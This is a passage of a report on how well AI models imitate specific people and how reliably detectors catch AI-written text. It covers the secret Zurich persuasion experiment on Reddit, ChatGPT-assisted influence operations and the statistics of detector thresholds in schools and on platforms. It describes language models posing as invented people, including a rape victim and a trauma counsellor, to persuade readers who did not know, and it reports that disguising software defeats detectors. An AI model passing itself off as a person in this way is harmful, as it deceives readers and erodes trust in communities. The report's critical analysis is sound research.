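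The friends complained that the imitation used too many emojis, repeated the same greeting in the same format, and used one of the author's favourite expressions too early in the conversation. One friend had expected the author to push back when insulted, but the system ignored the insult. Another recognised the real author when he mentioned a trip they had taken together.

The imitations in the verification experiments had too much variety, while here several friends noticed too much repetition. The same imitation can have both faults, because a model may vary its ordinary phrasing more than the person does and still overuse the few expressions it treats as characteristic. Starbuck made a similar mistake with semicolons, since he had noticed that his wife used them but not how.

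When the researchers asked directly at the end, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI. The other 14 apparently accepted the system as human, whether or not they took it for their friend. However, the system imitated only one person, who had helped design both it and the study. He also had to hold two conversations at once in the final round, which may have made him sound less like himself.

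Judges who know they may be talking to a machine are harder to fool. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The prompted models received a sample of the person's chats and could look up information from the person's past messages.

| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
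| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

GPT-4o with an informal persona passed as human with 84% of the people who read its Turing test transcripts. When it imitated someone the judge knew, it passed in 5% of chats. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that the judges' knowledge of that person explains the whole gap. For example, Shi and colleagues' participants learned after every chat whether they had guessed correctly, so they could improve with practice. But the prompted models were again too polished and enthusiastic, even when they included the right personal details.

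*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two tasks most directly. Seven people who had known a volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had read only a basic profile ranked the same sets of replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Each set contained the volunteer's real reply and others by versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

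Friends ranked the real reply first more often than any machine reply. Strangers did not, and they significantly preferred the replies of one system that had retrieved memories in its prompt but no further training. With friends, the systems that used only retrieved material did worst, and those that also used fine-tuning did best. The study covers one volunteer and 12 judges, so the size of the difference may not hold for other people.

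Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by trained writers. When the AI was only prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human versions for closeness to the author's style, while the others had no clear preference. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups usually chose its version, with estimated probabilities of 74% for the trained readers and 80% for the others.

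## What this means for deception, schools and platforms

Most of the judges in these experiments knew they might be reading a machine's words, but targets of deception usually have no such warning. Language models recently wrote as invented people for unsuspecting readers in an academic experiment on Reddit and in two political influence campaigns.

### Invented people on Reddit

In the Reddit community r/changemyview, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had language models write replies there. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 after excluding those that had since disappeared.

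The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | How the model wrote it | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | From the post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | From the post and guesses about its author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community style | From the post, after fine-tuning on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% |
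| Ordinary users' replies, for comparison | | 3% |

The comparison with ordinary users favors the models. For each post, software generated 16 replies, and another language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. The human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however little effort went into it.

In *META*, the subreddit's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the people the models had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. It is unclear whether the researchers prompted the models to adopt these characters or the models invented them to support their arguments. The personal details in the "personalised" replies described the reader, and the draft mentions no character for the writer, but it may not include all the prompts.

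The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence that the text looked human than it seems, because nobody asked users what they thought. The subreddit's rules also seem to discourage such accusations, since the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under their announcement. Reddit's administrators had already removed some of the accounts for violating the site's terms of service. The moderators did not give the exact reason, so the administrators may have identified those accounts by something other than the writing.

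The experiment also doesn't show that sounding like a member of the community helped. The model trained on the community's successful replies won deltas about half as often as the generic version, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The community version used only GPT-4o, while the other two used a mixture of three models, so the training may not have caused the difference. Deltas measure persuasion, and a reply can persuade without seeming especially human.

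The researchers themselves revealed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025, as their ethics approval required, and no reader or detector had exposed it before then. The moderators told users on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and complained that the researchers had switched from the arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

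The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks. At first it defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers then decided not to publish, a university spokesperson confirmed (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

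Some of the harm occurs even if the comments persuaded no one. Retraction Watch also quotes Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, someone who posts on the subreddit about a real assault may have to convince readers that a person wrote the post.

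### Seven journalists who did not exist

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted a Russian influence operation and an Iranian one. The operators of the Iranian one, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", used the names of seven fake journalists to offer online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

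*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, which about a dozen outlets published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traced columns under that name to a small Florida newspaper, the American political site Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

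The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also had it write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which received few likes, views or replies. A comment from an unknown account can easily go unnoticed whoever wrote it, so the low engagement doesn't show that readers recognised the comments as machine-written.

The same operators used the same chatbot to write both the articles and the comments, so writing quality probably doesn't explain why only the articles found an audience. An editor had accepted the articles, and they ran in a publication that already had readers. OpenAI found that, among the campaigns it investigated, those that placed false stories in established media also seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians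 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Much of the work in the Russian operation was not AI-generated. Its operators set up a false research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did genuine research without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But the Russian accounts mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI concluded that both operations worked much as elaborate propaganda campaigns did before chatbots, and that AI only sped up parts of the work.

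These campaigns used prompting to produce fluent English and save time. The false identities got their credibility from bylines, an invented institution and real employees rather than from the prompts. A persona prompt changes how a text sounds, which mattered a great deal in a Turing test because the judges had nothing else to go on. An editor who receives a pitch from a stranger could also check whether that person exists.

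Checking the text might have helped less. A detector might have flagged one of these articles, but it might also have flagged the work of a real freelancer who had asked ChatGPT to improve their English. Schools face the same difficulty.

### How many false accusations to accept

An institution that wants to use a detector has to choose one and set its threshold. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago propose a method in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The institution first decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, which they call a policy cap. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and picks the detector with the lowest miss rate:

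minimise the miss rate, subject to false-positive rate ≤ cap

Detectors use different scales, so comparing them at the same score would be misleading. At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, the detector missed at most 4.4% of them in any genre.

The researchers tested the method on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by each of four AI models. When false accusations were capped at 0.5% of human passages, only Pangram caught nearly all the AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did much better with a cap of 1%. Even with a cap of 0.01%, or one false accusation in 10,000, Pangram missed about 1% of most models' texts.

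However, 1,992 passages are too few to confirm that Pangram would stay within such a strict cap elsewhere. A single false positive in this sample would have made the rate 0.05%, so meeting the cap required having none. If the passages were independent, zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

A school also can't simply copy these thresholds, because Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and none of the six genres was student essays. The AI passages came from prompting a model to give the same content in new words, so the miss rates don't cover text written in a persona or in imitation of a particular writer.

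Institutions would do better to measure false positives on their own older texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* did this with application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very low false positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero, as long as only the label "AI" counted as a flag.

Another problem for platforms is that many posts are very short. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human restaurant reviews under 50 words as AI-generated, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.3%. The samples were small, but both rates are several times higher than a 0.5% cap.

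Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, models and disguising tools to keep changing, so they recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators give banks.

### One thousand essays

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human work. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 900 essays by honest students. The number of AI essays it misses depends on how the cheating students prompted the model. A good commercial detector typically misses 1% of text from plain prompts, but in Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations and Originality.ai missed 18%.

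| Miss rate | AI essays missed | AI essays caught | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 4.5 | 4.8% |
| 18% | 18 | 82 | 4.5 | 5.2% |

Better prompts let more cheating students go undetected but hardly change how much the school can trust a flag. If the school lowered the threshold to catch those students and the false-positive rate rose to 2%, the detector would flag 18 honest students on average instead of 4.5.

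The amount of cheating matters much more. If p is the share of essays written by AI, f the false-positive rate and m the miss rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would wrongly flag about five students and catch eight to ten of the AI essays, so 33% to 38% of its flags would be wrong. Flags are therefore least reliable in classes where almost all students write their own essays.

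Each student's risk of a false flag also grows with every essay. If a detector is right about 99.5% of human work and its errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of at least one false flag. Even with a detector this accurate, a school that treats every flag as proof would eventually accuse many honest students.

### Several texts from one source

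Checking several texts together makes it much harder for AI writing to escape. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientists in Epoch AI's test, so one such text had nearly an even chance of passing. If each miss were independent, the chance that five texts would all pass is

0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

Real misses are correlated, because the same person tends to use the same model and prompt on similar subjects. As an invented example, suppose the detector misses 86% of the texts from half of all users and 10% from the other half. The overall miss rate is still 48%, but the chance that five texts from one user all escape is

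(0.86⁵ + 0.10⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.235, or 23.5%

That is more than nine times what the figure would be if misses were independent. Epoch AI's 48% comes from one imitation of each of 33 scientists, so it doesn't show how strongly misses by a single user would be correlated.

More texts also mean more chances for a false positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that the false-positive rate rose when applicants submitted several essays and a single flag counted against them. Requiring more than one flag easily limits the increase. The table assumes independent errors, a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 48%.

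| Rule for flagging a writer | Honest writers flagged | AI users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One text, flagged | 0.5% | 52% |
| Five texts, at least one flagged | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Five texts, at least two flagged | 0.02% | 84% |
| Ten texts, at least two flagged | 0.1% | 99% |

Checking five texts and requiring at least two flags catches more AI users and accuses fewer honest writers than checking one text. The real improvement would be smaller because errors are correlated.

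The general principle does have experimental support. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) found that even text tuned to fool detectors can again be distinguished from human writing when many documents are available.

Platforms can benefit from this more than schools can. An account that posts every day soon provides hundreds of texts, and the platform can also look at when and how it posts. A lecturer may have only two or three essays from each student. AI companies have a further advantage because they can see the prompts as well as the text. OpenAI could tell, for example, that the people behind the fake journalists wrote most of their prompts in Persian.

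### When a person writes and a model edits

The calculations so far treat each essay as either human or AI, but many texts are a mix. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract and also wrote a new one from the article. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

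| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Polished abstracts, 2013–2015 | 64% | 38% |
| Polished abstracts, 2023–2025 | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts from the article, 2013–2015 | 97% | 84% |
| New abstracts from the article, 2023–2025 | 97% | 85% |

The polishing prompt included a request to make the prose sound more human, and Pangram still flagged most of the results. This fits the other evidence that asking a model to sound human does little to evade a good classifier, although the test had no comparison prompt without that request.

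Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize writers for acceptable editing. They also found that software sold to disguise AI text defeated both detectors almost completely. They therefore argue that an honest writer who edits with AI runs a greater risk than a cheat who hides AI use. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram largely resisted another such product, so this part of the argument depends on which products are current.

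The claim about honest editing also depends on what counts as editing. The prompt told Gemini to make at least some changes and did not limit it to grammar, and many teachers would object to a model rewriting a student's sentences. Karr and colleagues acknowledge that their polished texts do not represent grammar correction alone. Where a school does allow this kind of help, a policy cap does not protect students, because it limits false positives only on text that no model has touched. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of recent polished abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

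The differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Among recent originals, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 24% in political science, compared with 10% in computer science and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly, and they advise schools to expect more flags outside the sciences.

Neither detector flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If the detectors simply misclassified the normal style of these fields as AI writing, they should have flagged some of those too. Greater use of AI by recent authors in these fields seems a likelier reason that newer abstracts were flagged.

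### What suspicion costs honest writers

Detectors may still be unfair to particular groups of writers. An earlier study found that many public detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often than native speakers, though *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that the study's dataset was small. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises a similar concern about autistic writers. It tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so it provides little evidence about the commercial detectors schools use now.

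Groups of writers are hard to compare because they may also differ in subject and purpose. *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The author and subject stay the same, so a change in score must come from the editing. Of the 13 detectors tested, some gave lower AI scores after editing and others gave higher scores to the same text. Heavier editing went with larger changes in score.

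A non-native speaker who pays an editor therefore can't know whether the edited text will look more or less like AI unless they know which detector the reader will use. The same uncertainty affects anyone who changes their own style to avoid suspicion. A student might remove long words, semicolons or dashes, add a few mistakes, or avoid permitted grammar help. If the detector was unlikely to flag the essay anyway, the student has made it worse unnecessarily.

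Some of these changes could backfire. For example, a student who uses a wider vocabulary to seem more human could make the text look more like AI writing. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, the AI passages had a higher average type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) than human passages of about the same length, for all four models in all six genres. In Amazon reviews, the ratio was 0.79 for people and 0.85 to 0.89 for the models.

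Suspicious readers may be a greater danger to honest writers than detection software. The readers in Russell and colleagues' study who seldom used language models flagged about half of the human articles, whereas the best commercial detectors flag well under 1% of human text in most tests. A student who writes plainly and makes mistakes to satisfy a suspicious teacher may be acting sensibly, but they are learning to write badly. Keeping drafts and notes is a better defence because the student doesn't have to change the writing.

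### Honest uses of the same prompts

Prompts that make a model sound like a particular kind of person have many legitimate uses. Developers use them to test a chatbot on simulated customers before real ones. A novelist might ask for a character's letter in a voice unlike the narrator's. Someone who finds formal English difficult might ask for a reply in their own casual style, or for a simpler version of a hospital letter.

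Accessibility concerns have also influenced what AI companies release. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to its text, could make detection much more accurate, but OpenAI has not released a watermarking tool to the public. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that OpenAI said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers.

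Unlike the Zurich experiment, these uses do not deceive anyone about something that matters to them. The CMV Mod Team made this point by citing OpenAI, which had studied its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions, without posting anything to the people in them. The subreddit's rule is also aimed at concealment, since it bans undisclosed AI content. A ban on persona prompts would be much too broad, and it could not be enforced from the finished text.

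### Whether to punish on the basis of a score

In a 2024 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, two-thirds of American teachers reported using detectors regularly, although many major universities caution against them. Schools therefore need a rule for what should happen after a detector flags a text.

Karr and colleagues argue that a detector's score should never be enough to establish misconduct. Their best argument is that the score measures wording, while the school wants to know who did the work. A student who developed an argument and had a model polish it may receive the same score as one who supplied only a title. Greater accuracy would not solve this, because a model did write the sentences in both cases. A score is also hard to contest because, unlike a plagiarism report, it gives the student no original passage to check.

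The best argument for using detectors in decisions about sanctions is that the alternatives are often worse. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends training and responsible use rather than bans, with rules that the whole institution agrees on. Teachers will have suspicions with or without software, and many are likely to judge badly without it. In the example of 1,000 essays, with a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, an AI essay is 0.90 / 0.005 = 180 times as likely to be flagged as a human one. Teachers have few other signs that are nearly as informative. Ignoring flags would also be unfair to students who do their own work and compete for the same grades.

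This argument is strongest where a school bans all AI writing and has measured the detector's errors on its own students' work. It is weak where the school allows AI editing, because the score can't show whether a student broke the rules. Even under a total ban, about one flag in 20 in the example would be wrong, or one in three if cheating were rare. Those error rates are too high for a school to fail or expel students based on a score alone.

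Both sides accept that other evidence should count. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation, while *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* suggests keystroke logs or video of the writing session. A flag is a good reason to ask for such evidence. But recording every keystroke is intrusive, and schools should not treat students as guilty just because they saved no drafts. Talking with the student about the essay is a fairer first step.

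Platforms can often act on weaker evidence than schools can, because wrongly hiding a restaurant review does far less damage than wrongly failing a student. They can also wait until an account has posted several suspicious texts. A mistaken removal would do more harm in a community such as r/changemyview, where it could silence someone telling the truth about an assault.
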